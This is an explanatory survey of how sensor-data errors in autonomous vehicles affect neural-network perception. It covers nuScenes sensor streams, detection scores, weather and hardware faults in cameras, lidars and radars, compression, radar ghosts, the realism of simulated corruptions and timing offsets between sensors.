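# Data quality problems in autonomous-vehicle sensor data and their consequences for learning systems

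## What does an autonomous vehicle record, and when are the data bad?

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or truck that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a journey. It measures its surroundings with cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), then computes what is nearby, how nearby objects will move and where to go. Neural networks now do most of that computing. Engineers train the networks on recordings of real driving, test them on other recordings, and then run them in the vehicle on live measurements from the same kinds of sensor.

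The recordings contain errors. Mud can cover a lens, a clock can run late, a knock can turn a camera by a degree, or a person labeling the recording can draw the box around a cyclist in the wrong place. Many of these errors do no measurable harm, but others can hide a pedestrian.

### The streams

The self-driving company nuTonomy (now Motional) collected nuScenes, one of the most widely used public recordings of driving, with two small electric cars in Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, which the team picked by hand from 15 hours of driving. Each car produces the following streams, where a stream is the continuous output of one sensor or one network.

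| Stream | What it measures | How often | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cameras | Brightness and color | 12 images a second each | 1600 × 900 pixel JPEG images |
| One lidar | Distance and reflectance, up to 70 m | 20 sweeps a second | Cloud of 3D points |
| Five radars | Distance, direction and approach speed, up to 250 m | 13 scans a second each | Sparse list of returns |
| Satellite and inertial unit | Position, heading and tilt | 1,000 updates a second | Numbers |
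| Controller network | Speed, acceleration, torque, steering angle, wheel speeds | Varies by message | Numbers |

A camera records no distances, so software has to estimate them from the picture. The nuScenes cameras set their own exposure time, up to a limit that Scale AI, which labeled the dataset, puts at 20 milliseconds. A car moving at 10 meters per second, an ordinary city speed, covers 20 centimeters in that time. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) write in *nuScenes Revisited*, a retrospective on the dataset, that the team cut the top 300 rows of pixels from every image because that part of the view is seldom relevant to driving. The cut suits a network that detects cars, but it might not suit one that has to read a traffic light almost overhead.

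A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. The nuScenes lidar spins, and each of its 32 lasers traces a ring of about 1,080 points, so one full scan, or sweep, gives about 34,500 points in 50 milliseconds. Each point is accurate to about 2 centimeters, but the lidar records the first and last points of a sweep 50 milliseconds apart, and a car moving at 10 meters per second travels half a meter in that time.

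Radar measures distance from the delay of a radio echo and speed from the change in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect), though only the part of the speed that points toward or away from the sensor. Radar returns are much sparser than lidar points and less exact in position. The nuScenes radars also scan a flat plane and cannot measure height, so an overhead sign and a stopped truck can produce similar returns.

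The controller network, or CAN bus, carries data about the vehicle itself. It is shared wiring on which the control units for steering, brakes and motor broadcast short numeric messages, each on its own schedule. Other research fleets record these messages too. Audi's *Sensor setup*, a page about the company's research car, lists bus data on the vehicle's state and the driver's control inputs. Software combines such signals with other measurements to estimate the ego state, meaning the vehicle's own position, speed, acceleration and turning rate.

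These streams run at different rates. The nuScenes engineers aligned the cameras with the lidar by triggering each camera when the spinning beam crosses the middle of that camera's view. Because the cameras take twelve pictures a second and the lidar makes twenty sweeps, some sweeps have no picture. The radars do not support triggering.

The dataset has two keyframes per second, each a set of images, lidar points and radar returns from nearly the same moment. Human annotators drew 3D boxes around objects of 23 classes in each of the 40,000 keyframes, about 1.4 million boxes in total. A 3D box is seven numbers: three for the position of its center, three for its width, length and height, and one for the direction it faces. The box and the object's class together make up the label, which a network learns to reproduce.

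### From the sensors to a planned path

Suppose the nuScenes car is driving at 10 meters per second and a cyclist is crossing the road 20 meters ahead. The lidar beam passes over the cyclist, the front camera takes an image, and a radar return arrives within a few hundredths of a second.

Software on the car first corrects the lidar sweep for the car's own movement. It shifts each point to where the lidar would have recorded it if the car had stayed where it was at the sweep's timestamp. This step, called ego-motion compensation, uses high-frequency odometry (running estimates of the distance covered and the turns made). Fong and colleagues note that the published files contain only the corrected points. Nobody can undo the correction, so any error in the odometry stays in the file.

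A single sweep may leave only a handful of points on a cyclist, so detectors usually combine several sweeps. Caesar and colleagues tested this with PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, by moving the points of earlier sweeps into the coordinates of the newest one and labeling each point with its age. Using ten sweeps, or half a second of data, instead of one cut the average error in an object's estimated speed from 1.21 to 0.30 meters per second. The gain depends on knowing how the car moved during that half second. If the car relied on wheel speed for this, a 2 percent error in the speed would misplace the oldest points by about 10 centimeters.

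PointPillars then divides the ground around the car into a bird's-eye-view grid, meaning one seen from above. The grid covers a square 100 meters on a side with 25-centimeter cells, 160,000 in all, most of them empty. The network converts the points above each occupied cell into a short list of numbers, then processes the grid much as it would an image.

A fused detector, which combines several sensors, has to align the camera data with the lidar data. One common design estimates how far away each part of the image is, uses those estimates to spread the image features over the grid, and stacks them on the lidar features, so that the cells around the cyclist hold both. Other designs don't use a shared grid. Fong and colleagues describe one, SparseLIF, which proposes candidate objects from the camera images and then uses both camera and lidar features for each one.

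Whatever the design, the camera and the lidar have to agree on where things are. Fong and colleagues write the conversion from lidar to camera coordinates as a chain of three steps, which reads from right to left:

T = T(camera ← car) × T(car at image time ← car at lidar time) × T(car ← lidar)

Projecting a lidar point into a camera image takes three steps. The first converts the point from the lidar's coordinates to the car's, the second corrects for the car's motion between the lidar sweep and the picture, and the third converts the point to the camera's coordinates. The first and third steps use calibration, the stored position and angle of each sensor on the vehicle. The second uses the ego state and the timestamps of the sweep and the picture. An error in any step can place a cyclist's lidar points on the wall behind the cyclist in the image.

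The detector outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a class, a confidence and a velocity. Further software links the boxes over time, predicts where each object will go, and plans a path, which is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. The planner also takes in a map and the car's ego state. The path then goes to the steering, motor and brakes. Some newer systems train one network to perform most or all of these steps, but they still take in the same measurements and output a path.

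A planner needs an accurate estimate of the cyclist's speed to predict where the cyclist will be. At 10 meters per second, the car reaches the crossing point in two seconds. With a single sweep, the average error in the cyclist's speed is 1.21 meters per second, so the predicted position is off by 2.4 meters by then, which is more than the width of most cars. With ten sweeps, the position error is 0.6 meters.

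### How a detector gets its score

Most of the evidence on bad sensor data comes as changes in two scores, mAP and NDS.

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and its user chooses a cutoff score that a box must reach to count. Precision is the share of counted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cutoff varies. In nuScenes, a detection matches an object if their centers are within a set distance of each other on the ground. Many other benchmarks require the two boxes to overlap, but Caesar and colleagues point out that a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight error in position leaves no overlap. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over ten classes and four matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters.

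The nuScenes detection score, NDS, gives half its weight to mAP and half to five average errors. The benchmark computes these errors for detections within 2 meters of the true object. They cover position in meters, size, heading in radians, velocity in meters per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is standing or sitting.

NDS = [5 × mAP + sum over the five errors of (1 − min(1, error))] ÷ 10

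PointPillars had a mAP of 0.305 on the test set, with errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Five times the mAP is 1.525, the five terms in brackets add up to 3.00, and a tenth of the total gives an NDS of 0.45. MonoDIS, a detector that uses only cameras, had nearly the same mAP (0.304) but an NDS of 0.38. It located objects less accurately, and its speed error was 1.55 meters per second. Because the formula caps each error at 1, its speed estimates added nothing to its score.

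Because of the cap, NDS can miss damage from bad data. A fault that raised MonoDIS's speed error from 1.55 to 5 meters per second would not lower its NDS, although a planner would certainly be worse off. The generous matching distances similarly soften the penalty for position errors. If a fault shifted every box from an otherwise perfect detector 0.6 meters sideways, the boxes would fail to match at 0.5 meters but match at the other three distances. The mAP would be 0.75, the position error 0.6 meters, and the NDS still 0.815, even though a shift of that size can determine whether a parked car appears to block the lane.

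Neither score measures what the vehicle does next. Fong and colleagues cite evidence that NDS corresponds more closely than mAP to the quality of the resulting plans. Since 2020, the benchmark has also used a planning-based measure, which compares the plan a planner makes from the detector's boxes with the plan it makes from human labels, so a perfect detector scores zero.

### Quality depends on the task

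Whether a recording is good depends on what it is used for. *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Chen and Sha, 2025) takes the principle that data should be "fit for purpose" from the wider literature on data quality and applies it to each driving task separately. It lists seven properties to check: completeness, consistency, correctness, noise, redundancy, relevance and timeliness. For example, a system that detects obstacles needs correct and timely data, while an investigator reconstructing an incident can wait but needs a complete record. Zhou and colleagues treat the buildings beside a highway as redundant for driving along it, but a car that is parking or working out its position needs them in more detail.

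These are arguments rather than measurements, but nuImages is a real case. Released after the main nuScenes dataset, it contains 93,000 labeled camera images from nearly 500 drives. It was meant to include lidar data too, but the calibration and synchronization procedures had changed during collection. This made it hard to guarantee that lidar and camera would line up, so only the images were published. Such a problem can arise without any sensor failing. The recordings are still good for detecting objects in 2D images, because the labels are outlines drawn on the images themselves and don't depend on lidar alignment. Other researchers have since used them to pretrain the camera part of 3D detectors. But the same drives are bad data for training a detector that fuses camera and lidar, or at least data of uncertain quality.

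The same team threw out whole nuScenes scenes when it could not align the sensors well enough, and never released data from the extra lidars that covered the cars' blind spots because of quality problems. The published dataset is therefore cleaner than what the cars recorded. Experiments that add errors to nuScenes start with cleaner data than most fleets have.

### Five kinds of sensor fault

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) propose five categories, based on cause, for faults in exteroceptive sensors (those that measure the outside world, here cameras, lidars and radars). They have also published a toolkit that adds such faults to clean recordings.

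Hardware faults occur in the sensor's parts. For example, as a lidar's laser diode ages, its light weakens and distant objects disappear from the point cloud. Environmental faults come from outside the sensor, as when mud on a camera's window blocks part of the image. In a calibration fault, the stored description of the sensor is wrong, though the sensor itself may work perfectly. If vibration loosens a camera's mount and the camera turns slightly, the software keeps using the old angle. Software faults occur in the sensor's processing, before any neural network receives the data. If the firmware loses packets, for instance, a slice of a lidar sweep goes missing. Synergistic faults are combinations whose effect differs from the sum of the parts. For example, a small crack can let moisture into a lens, and the crack and condensation together scatter light in patterns that neither would cause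 alone.

The classification groups data problems by root cause rather than symptom, with some odd results. Heat that bends a radar's housing counts as a hardware fault, while heat that makes its stored calibration drift counts as a calibration fault. Possenti and colleagues put timing errors between sensors under software because they usually start in the firmware that timestamps the data. Sorting by cause is useful because the cause often determines both the remedy and the applicable safety standard. The standards treat a broken part differently from a sensor blinded by fog.

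The category of synergistic faults has the least support, because Possenti and colleagues derived its entries by combining faults from the other four categories rather than by collecting cases from real vehicles. The taxonomy also does not establish how common any of the faults are.

The taxonomy also leaves out two sources of error that matter a great deal to learning systems. It covers only cameras, lidars and radars, so it omits the controller network and the satellite and inertial units. Yet errors in the car's estimate of its own motion also affect the other data streams. Fong and colleagues found that some radar velocities in nuScenes do not point along the line to the radar, as they should. They suspect, among other things, that the radar corrected for the car's movement with unfiltered odometry. If so, the radar itself was working properly. The taxonomy also omits labeling errors.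 A recording can pass every test of sensor health and still teach a network the wrong thing because someone drew a box in the wrong place.

### Four routes to harm

Bad data can affect a model's input while the vehicle is driving, its input during training, its training labels, and the test that decides whether it is good enough. A single fault can affect all four. For example, if a front camera has turned by one degree and nobody has updated its calibration, objects appear 35 centimeters to one side of their true positions at a distance of 20 meters, and 1.75 meters to one side at 100 meters.

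While the car drives, a fused detector receives camera and lidar evidence that puts the cyclist in different places. The detector may report the cyclist in the wrong position, report two cyclists, or report none because its confidence score is too low. The network is unchanged, so the errors affect only this car's detections and end when somebody recalibrates the camera.

If the same car has been collecting training data, the error also affects every vehicle that later runs the network. Because training adjusts a network until its output matches the labels, the network can learn to compensate for a one-degree error that appears in all the recordings. It will then misplace objects in a car whose camera is straight. If the error varies from car to car, the network is more likely to learn to rely less on the camera. This makes it perform worse on clear days but may help on the road, where cameras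 do turn, so developers sometimes add such errors to training data on purpose.

A misaligned camera can cause label errors even for networks that never use the camera. At long range, where the lidar returns nothing, the nuScenes annotators took an object's side-to-side position from the camera image, its distance from the radar, and its length from what is typical for that type of vehicle. If the camera were turned by one degree, the box for a truck 100 meters away would be off by 1.75 meters, and a radar-only detector trained on such boxes would learn the error.

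Errors in test data don't change the networks being tested, but they can lead a developer who trusts the scores to deploy the worse one. If the test recordings come from the same car as the training recordings, with boxes displaced in the same way, a correct detector loses points and a detector that learned the displacement gains them. nuScenes has a mild and well-documented problem of this kind. Its annotators kept a box if at least one lidar or radar point fell inside it, whether or not any camera could see the object. Camera-only detectors therefore lose points for missing objects that do not appear in their images.

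## What goes wrong within a single camera, lidar or radar stream?

Weather affects each sensor differently. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compares camera, lidar and radar frames from the public RADIATE dataset. Fog, rain and snow blurred the camera images, and snowflakes filled the lidar frames with dense false points. The radar's main weakness was coarse resolution, which matters most at long range.

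A detector working from flawed sensor data can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong place. The type of error depends largely on the physics of the sensor.

### Cameras

A camera lens focuses light onto a grid of pixels behind a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colors, evens out bright and dark areas, and reduces noise.

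Low sun or oncoming headlights can saturate pixels, which means they reach their maximum value. A white van and the glare around it then come out the same white, and a detector may miss the van. In darkness the pixels collect too little light, and random noise makes up more of the signal. A longer exposure collects more light but smears anything that moves relative to the camera. If a car turns at 20 degrees per second during the 20-millisecond exposure that nuScenes allows, the view turns by 0.4 degrees. That is about 8 pixels near the middle of an image that is 1,600 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees. A pedestrian half a meter wide and 40 meters away is only 14 pixels wide in the same image.

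Blur can also make camera-only detectors misplace objects, because such detectors judge distance partly from apparent size. The same pedestrian, if 1.7 meters tall, appears about 49 pixels high. If a bump in the road adds 2 pixels of vertical smear, the pedestrian looks 1.6 meters closer. That error exceeds the two strictest matching distances in the nuScenes benchmark, 0.5 and 1 meter.

A raindrop on the lens bends light and distorts one patch of the image, while condensation blurs the whole image. Possenti and colleagues list several faults inside the camera. Dead pixels show up as fixed dark or bright dots. A white-balance error tints the whole picture, and a processor that fails to finish reconstructing the colors leaves it pixelated. A lidar's laser can also permanently damage a camera's pixels.

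*RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used test of how such faults affect camera-based 3D perception. It adds eight corruptions to clean nuScenes images: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, color quantization (fewer distinct colors), camera crash (some cameras produce no images for a stretch of time) and lost frames (frames dropped at random). The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), covers 33 models, with each corruption at three severity levels.

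*RayD3D* (2026) reports more recent results on the same test. The table gives the share of its NDS on clean data that each of two camera-only detectors kept. Both were trained on images with simulated corruptions, so detectors trained only on clean images would probably do worse.

| Corruption | BEVDet | BEVDepth4D |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 93.7% | 95.0% |
| Brightness | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Color quantization | 91.6% | 92.6% |
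| Snow | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Motion blur | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Camera crash | 69.2% | 72.3% |
| Low light | 55.2% | 64.2% |
| Lost frames | 53.0% | 85.4% |
| Average | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Clean NDS | 0.386 | 0.491 |

In low light, BEVDet's NDS fell from 0.386 to about 0.213. This drop may understate the damage because half of NDS measures errors only on objects the detector still finds. BEVDepth4D uses earlier images as well as the current one, which probably explains why losing frames hurt it much less. Xie and colleagues also found that models using a longer stretch of past images were more robust.

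*RayD3D* uses clean lidar data to teach a camera network to estimate depth. This training raised BEVDet's average from 75.8 to 80.9 percent, and its score in snow from 81.2 to 90.7. Better depth estimates help a network interpret a poor image but can't replace a missing one, so the gain after a camera crash was under one point.

### Lossy video compression

Developers also degrade camera data on purpose when they compress it. A single full-HD camera recording 30 uncompressed images a second produces about 187 megabytes every second, or 670 gigabytes an hour. *AdaptAV* (2026) describes a system that sends video from a car to the cloud to update the car's vision network. H.264 compression shrank the Waymo recordings used to evaluate the system from 286 gigabytes to 4.2 gigabytes.

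JPEG and similar formats divide an image into small blocks, express each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and round the weak fine patterns to zero. Video formats such as H.264 and H.265 also predict each block from neighboring images and store only the difference. This compression should degrade small objects first, because a distant cyclist consists almost entirely of fine patterns, while a large truck remains recognizable without them.

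Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks*, tested how compression affects BEVFusion, a network that can run on camera images, lidar points or both. They were concerned with remote driving, in which a human operator takes over by mobile network. They measured upload speeds below 10 megabits per second almost 70 percent of the time on commercial 5G networks, while one 32-beam lidar needs about 44 megabits per second. They compressed nuScenes images at five levels, the mildest of which reduced the files to a fifth of their original size with little visible change.

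Average precision from camera images alone fell steadily as compression increased, with the largest drops for pedestrians and motorcycles. Merging all the lidar points within cubes of between 10 centimeters and 1 meter caused the largest drops for traffic cones and pedestrians. With 1-meter cubes, a pedestrian is represented by only a handful of points. The test used just 81 samples, so the ordering of the classes is more reliable than the size of any drop. The published nuScenes images are also already JPEG files, so the "uncompressed" baseline had lost some detail.

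*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) contains a similar result for video formats. H.265 hurt detection far more than H.264, and bicycles became nearly undetectable at low H.265 quality. The H.265 video had lower quality, so the difference reflects the settings as well as the format.

Compression can do less harm than this. *OASIS* (2026) presents a controller for the link between a car's sensors and its processor that continuously adjusts compression using feedback on driving-task performance. Fixed settings chosen because the image looks fine to a person don't protect task accuracy in this way. The controller cut the data sixfold on average, and task accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percent.

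### Lidar

A lidar records a point only if enough of its laser pulse comes back. Fog, rain and snow weaken the pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, model this loss with the Beer–Lambert law, which multiplies the returning light by

e^(−2αR)

where R is the distance to the object and α describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. In fog with a visibility of 100 meters, α is about 0.03 per meter. An object 20 meters away then returns 30 percent of the light it would return in clear air, and an object 50 meters away returns 5 percent. Distant objects thin out and then vanish.

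Droplets and snowflakes also reflect some light. The lidar records them as points in empty air, and a detector may report an object there or miss a real one among them. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, used two filters to count the snow points in winter recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Snow made up 9 percent of the points on average and 28 percent in the worst case.

Points go missing in clear weather too. For a surface wider than the laser beam, the returning light falls with the square of the distance. If white paint reflects 80 percent of the light and black paint 5 percent, a lidar that can just detect a white car at 80 meters can't detect a black one until it is 20 meters away. By the same rule, a laser that has faded to half power reaches only 71 percent as far. A film of water on asphalt removes the ground returns. A black car, a wet road and open sky can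 all leave only a gap in the data, so the causes are hard to tell apart.

Interference from another vehicle's lidar adds false points, because the sensor may record the other lidar's pulse as a reflection of its own. A stray pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires looks like an object 15 meters away. One such point does little harm because detectors look for clusters, but a stream of them can form a pattern.

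Robo3D, a 2023 benchmark, simulates many of these faults, including fog, snow, wet ground, interference and the missing echoes of dark vehicles. Later work tends to mix corruptions. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports scores on one validation set containing six types of corruption. On KITTI, a long-established driving dataset from Germany, two standard detectors, PointRCNN and SECOND, scored 61.0 and 62.2 out of 100 in average precision for cars. The paper's method, which prioritizes training data by how sensitive the detectors are to perturbation and makes the detectors more efficient, raised the scores to 64.4 and 67.1. Retraining the full-size detectors did about equally well.

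The rotation of the scanner while the car moves also distorts a sweep, but that is a problem of timing.

### Radar

An automotive radar sends out a series of radio signals, each rising in frequency. From the echoes it computes a large grid of signal strengths, with one cell for each combination of distance, angle and approach speed. Most cells contain only noise, so the radar applies a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) filter, which keeps a cell only if it stands out from its neighbors. The remaining cells form a short list of points. Two radars on a Mercedes-Benz test car together produced about 820 points per frame, while one sweep of the nuScenes lidar has 34,500.

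The filter can remove real objects. If a pedestrian stands beside a truck, the truck's strong echo raises the threshold for the cells around it, and the pedestrian's weak echo may fall below it. A detector trained on the resulting list cannot then recover the pedestrian. The filter also favors moving objects, because their approach speed differs from that of the stationary background.

This design suits a radar that only has to detect whether something is there. *STAR* (2026) argues that it suits 3D detection less well, because a network needs the weaker returns that show an object's outline. It cites four earlier studies in which changing the filtering level or point density substantially changed detection scores. Jung, who works at the carmaker Hyundai, and Kong (2026) address the same problem in *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems*.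 They propose a filter that selects points by percentile to preserve object shape, followed by a step that compares several frames to separate noise from real points. The method has to run on a car's limited hardware, and those limits are a large part of why radars discard so much.

Possenti and colleagues note that water, ice or mud on a radar's cover weakens the signal and detunes the antenna. Other radars can also interfere by adding structured noise. If this raises the general noise level, weak echoes fall below the filter's threshold and the affected objects stop appearing in the data.

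#### Ghosts

The best-documented false objects in radar data come from reflections. Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimeters, far longer than that of light. A surface acts as a mirror if its bumps are small compared with the wavelength, so plastered walls, guard rails and parked cars can all act as mirrors for radar.

Suppose a flat wall runs parallel to the road, 5 meters to the left of the radar, and a pedestrian stands 20 meters ahead and 2 meters to the left. The pedestrian's mirror image is 8 meters to the left, 3 meters behind the wall. The radar calculates an object's distance as half the signal's round trip and places the object in the direction the echo comes from. The signal can bounce off the wall on the way out, on the way back, both ways or neither, so one person can produce four detections.

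| Path of the signal | Measured distance | Where the radar places the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, pedestrian, radar | 20.1 m | 20.0 m ahead, 2.0 m left (correct) |
| Radar, wall, pedestrian, radar | 20.8 m | 20.7 m ahead, 2.1 m left |
| Radar, pedestrian, wall, radar | 20.8 m | 19.3 m ahead, 7.7 m left |
| Radar, wall, pedestrian, wall, radar | 21.5 m | 20.0 m ahead, 8.0 m left |

The second path puts a ghost just behind the real pedestrian. The last two put one behind the wall, where a map or lidar could show that it is false. When the pedestrian walks away from the road toward the wall, the ghost behind the wall mirrors that motion and moves toward the road. A tracker that doesn't account for the wall would register a pedestrian about to step into traffic.

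*The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) contains 111 recordings of pedestrians and cyclists near walls, parked cars, a curbstone and a guard rail, with reflections, or ghosts, labeled by hand. About 600,000 radar points are labeled as real objects and 100,000 as ghosts. When detectors were trained without the ghost labels, ghosts accounted for 36 to 59 percent of their false detections, depending on the detector and on whether it had to tell pedestrians from cyclists. These shares don't describe ordinary driving, because the car was parked in places chosen for their reflecting surfaces, but they do show that a detector readily mistakes ghosts for people if it hasn't been trained to tell them apart.

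Training networks to tell ghosts from real objects has had mixed results. In the same group's earlier *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), a network trained on labeled ghosts found 56 percent of the ghosts, and 53 percent of the points it called ghosts were ghosts. False detections of pedestrians and cyclists fell sharply. In the 2021 experiments, one detector's average precision on real pedestrians and cyclists dropped from 86.9 to 78.4 when it also had to identify ghosts. The networks also relied heavily on the measured approach speed. Without it, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from about 95 to 60 percent for real objects. For ghosts whose signal reaches the sensor by way of the wall, it fell below 5 percent.

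The reflections that cause ghosts can also be useful. Signals that bounce off the road beneath one car can reveal another car hidden in front of it, and engineers have used wall reflections to detect people around corners. Filtering out every reflection would discard this information.

Benchmarks for radar faults are scarcer than those for cameras and lidars. In one test, *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) added random distance errors of up to 5 meters to the radar input of two networks that estimate depth from radar and camera together. The errors changed the networks' results by at most 0.2 percent. Removing the radar raised one network's error by 155 percent and the other's by only 3 percent, so a model can look robust to bad radar data because it hardly uses radar.

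### Do synthetic faults predict real losses?

Most of the scores above come from clean recordings to which researchers added simulated faults. This takes little effort and keeps the labels, traffic and route identical, so any change in score comes from the fault. The method is useful only if the simulated fault resembles the real one.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for cameras in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took many semantic segmentation networks, which assign a class such as road or person to every pixel, trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear-weather street scenes. They scored each network on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at the third of five severity levels, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the two scores was 0.759, so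 the average score under synthetic corruptions accounts for a little over half of the variation between networks in real conditions.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted performance in real snow well, although it looks quite unlike real snow. Synthetic fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and less well than pictures of frost laid over the image. The brightness result is less informative than it seems, because that corruption makes images brighter and night makes them darker. The high average correlation may partly reflect that better networks tend to score higher on everything, which would produce some correlation even if the synthetic images resembled no weather at all.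 A correlation also shows only which networks will cope better than others, not how much performance they will lose. It would be perfect even if every network lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow.

This undermines the RoboBEV figures for fog. BEVDet kept 94 percent of its score in simulated fog, the smallest drop in the table, but if that fog is no more realistic than the fog Agnihotri and colleagues tested, the result is weak evidence of how BEVDet would perform in real fog. Whether simulated motion blur is realistic remains an open question, since ACDC has no set of blurred recordings to compare it with. Real camera damage is even rarer in these tests. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) surveys corruption benchmarks for object detection and describes one whose corruptions come from real camera damage.

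Fog is difficult to simulate for lidar as well. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), the field has no standard method. The results depend on details that test designers may overlook, such as droplet size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compared a calculation based on droplet sizes with a common shortcut that derives the fog's effect from visibility alone. The shortcut overestimated detection performance, though the difference was small in moderate fog. Networks that learn from real bad-weather recordings may do better. Lidar data generated by one of them, *WeatherGen* (2025), came closer to real fog, snow and rain than data from earlier simulators did.

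Yang and Bos ran five lidar detectors on recordings of real snow and found that average precision rose as the snowfall got heavier. In simulations, heavier snowfall makes detectors steadily worse. Precision rose both in the Michigan recordings, where the detectors had trained only on clear weather, and in the Canadian CADC dataset, where the researchers had tuned them on recordings with the snow points filtered out.

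Falling snow still did harm in the Michigan data, where Yang and Bos raised average precision by 6.7 percent on average by filtering out the snow points. But precision still rose with snowfall after filtering, both there and in the Canadian data, where filtering made almost no difference. Cars in heavier snow also had more lidar points on them, and the correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 in one dataset and 0.73 in the other. The number of points on a car was the strongest or joint strongest predictor of whether a detector found it, while snowfall itself had almost no predictive value.

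They attribute this to snow settling on cars. The snow makes a car slightly bigger and covers glossy paint, which can reflect a laser pulse away from the sensor, with a rough white surface that scatters some light back from any angle. In a separate controlled study, the same researchers measured both effects by comparing clean and snow-covered vehicles. Simulators usually add snow to the air but not to the cars.

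The comparison was between light and heavy snow, not between snow and clear weather, so it doesn't show that snow helps a lidar. It also covered only cars, and pedestrians don't collect a thick layer of snow. Some of the extra points may have come from snowflakes inside the car's labeled box. Still, a developer who relied on simulated snow would have expected the opposite trend in these recordings.

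Real recordings can also mislead when the weather is described only by a label such as "heavy snow". An earlier study cited by Yang and Bos found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50 percent in heavy snow, but it pooled four datasets recorded with different lidars, so part of the drop may come from the change of sensor. K-Radar, a dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings, sorts its test data by weather type. *RAF* (2026) re-sorted K-Radar's 58 sequences by camera visibility and found that the image was clear in 21, partly covered in 28 and completely covered in 9. A score for "heavy snow" may therefore average over images that show half the road and images that show none of it.

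Evidence of this kind is scarcest for radar. *S2R-Bench* (2025) pairs real and simulated snow, fog and brightness for cameras, lidars and radars. It simulates fog by placing droplets around the lidar and the radar in the same way. This is likely to exaggerate fog's effect on radar, because real fog droplets are typically hundredths of a millimeter across, and radar's 4-millimeter waves pass such small droplets almost undisturbed.

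## What does a timing error between sensors do to detection?

A camera and a lidar that both work perfectly can still place a moving cyclist in different positions because they measured the cyclist at different moments. The difference between those moments is the time offset. A detector that fuses the two sensors receives conflicting evidence about the position of anything that moved during the offset.

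### Where time offsets come from

Sensors run at different rates, so their measurements rarely coincide. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, describe a camera that takes ten pictures a second and a lidar that makes five sweeps. To use every picture, their software averages the bounding boxes from two pictures and fuses the result with one sweep. The pictures are 100 milliseconds apart, so no single moment matches both. Measuring every sample against one reference time would give a misalignment of 50 milliseconds even when the system works as designed. They propose instead that engineers specify when each sample should occur relative to the others, and count only departures from that timing as misalignment.

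Radars are harder to align. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox. Their radars fire at staggered times, partly to avoid interfering with one another, and are not timed to the lidar's rotation. Because one radar scan has few points, the software pools a full second of returns, so the oldest point can be a second older than the newest.

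Each sensor may also have its own clock. A quartz clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains 72 milliseconds in an hour, so engineers keep correcting the clocks over the vehicle's network. For *CATS-V2V*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept every sensor on two test cars within 1 millisecond of GPS time. They report that the offset in earlier datasets of cooperating vehicles and roadside sensors was usually more than 20 milliseconds. At a relative speed of 72 kilometers per hour, a 20-millisecond offset misplaces an object by 40 centimeters.

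A measurement can arrive late even if the sensor took it on time, because images must be processed and transmitted while other programs use the same computer. The cameras and lidars on Zoox's vehicles share a clock and run in step, but in a 30-minute log from a busy area, the newest camera or lidar data was sometimes a full frame (100 milliseconds) out of date when it reached the detector. Fan and colleagues call this staleness. They chose a busy scene to strain the computer, so the log doesn't show how often staleness occurs in ordinary driving.

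Stale data is a milder problem when its timestamp is correct, because the software can calculate the offset and correct for it. If the timestamp is wrong, any correction moves the data by the wrong amount.

### Hardware triggering and its limits

The most direct remedy is to make the sensors measure at the same moment. In hardware triggering, an electrical pulse from one sensor or a shared clock starts the others. The nuScenes engineers checked their triggering by projecting the lidar points of moving objects onto the images and judging by eye whether the outlines matched.

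*Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (Agrawal, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a circuit, built for a mast beside a school. At the start of each rotation, the lidar sends a pulse to a cheap microcontroller, which triggers each camera after a set delay. Each camera needs its own delay because the beam reaches the three cameras' views one after another.

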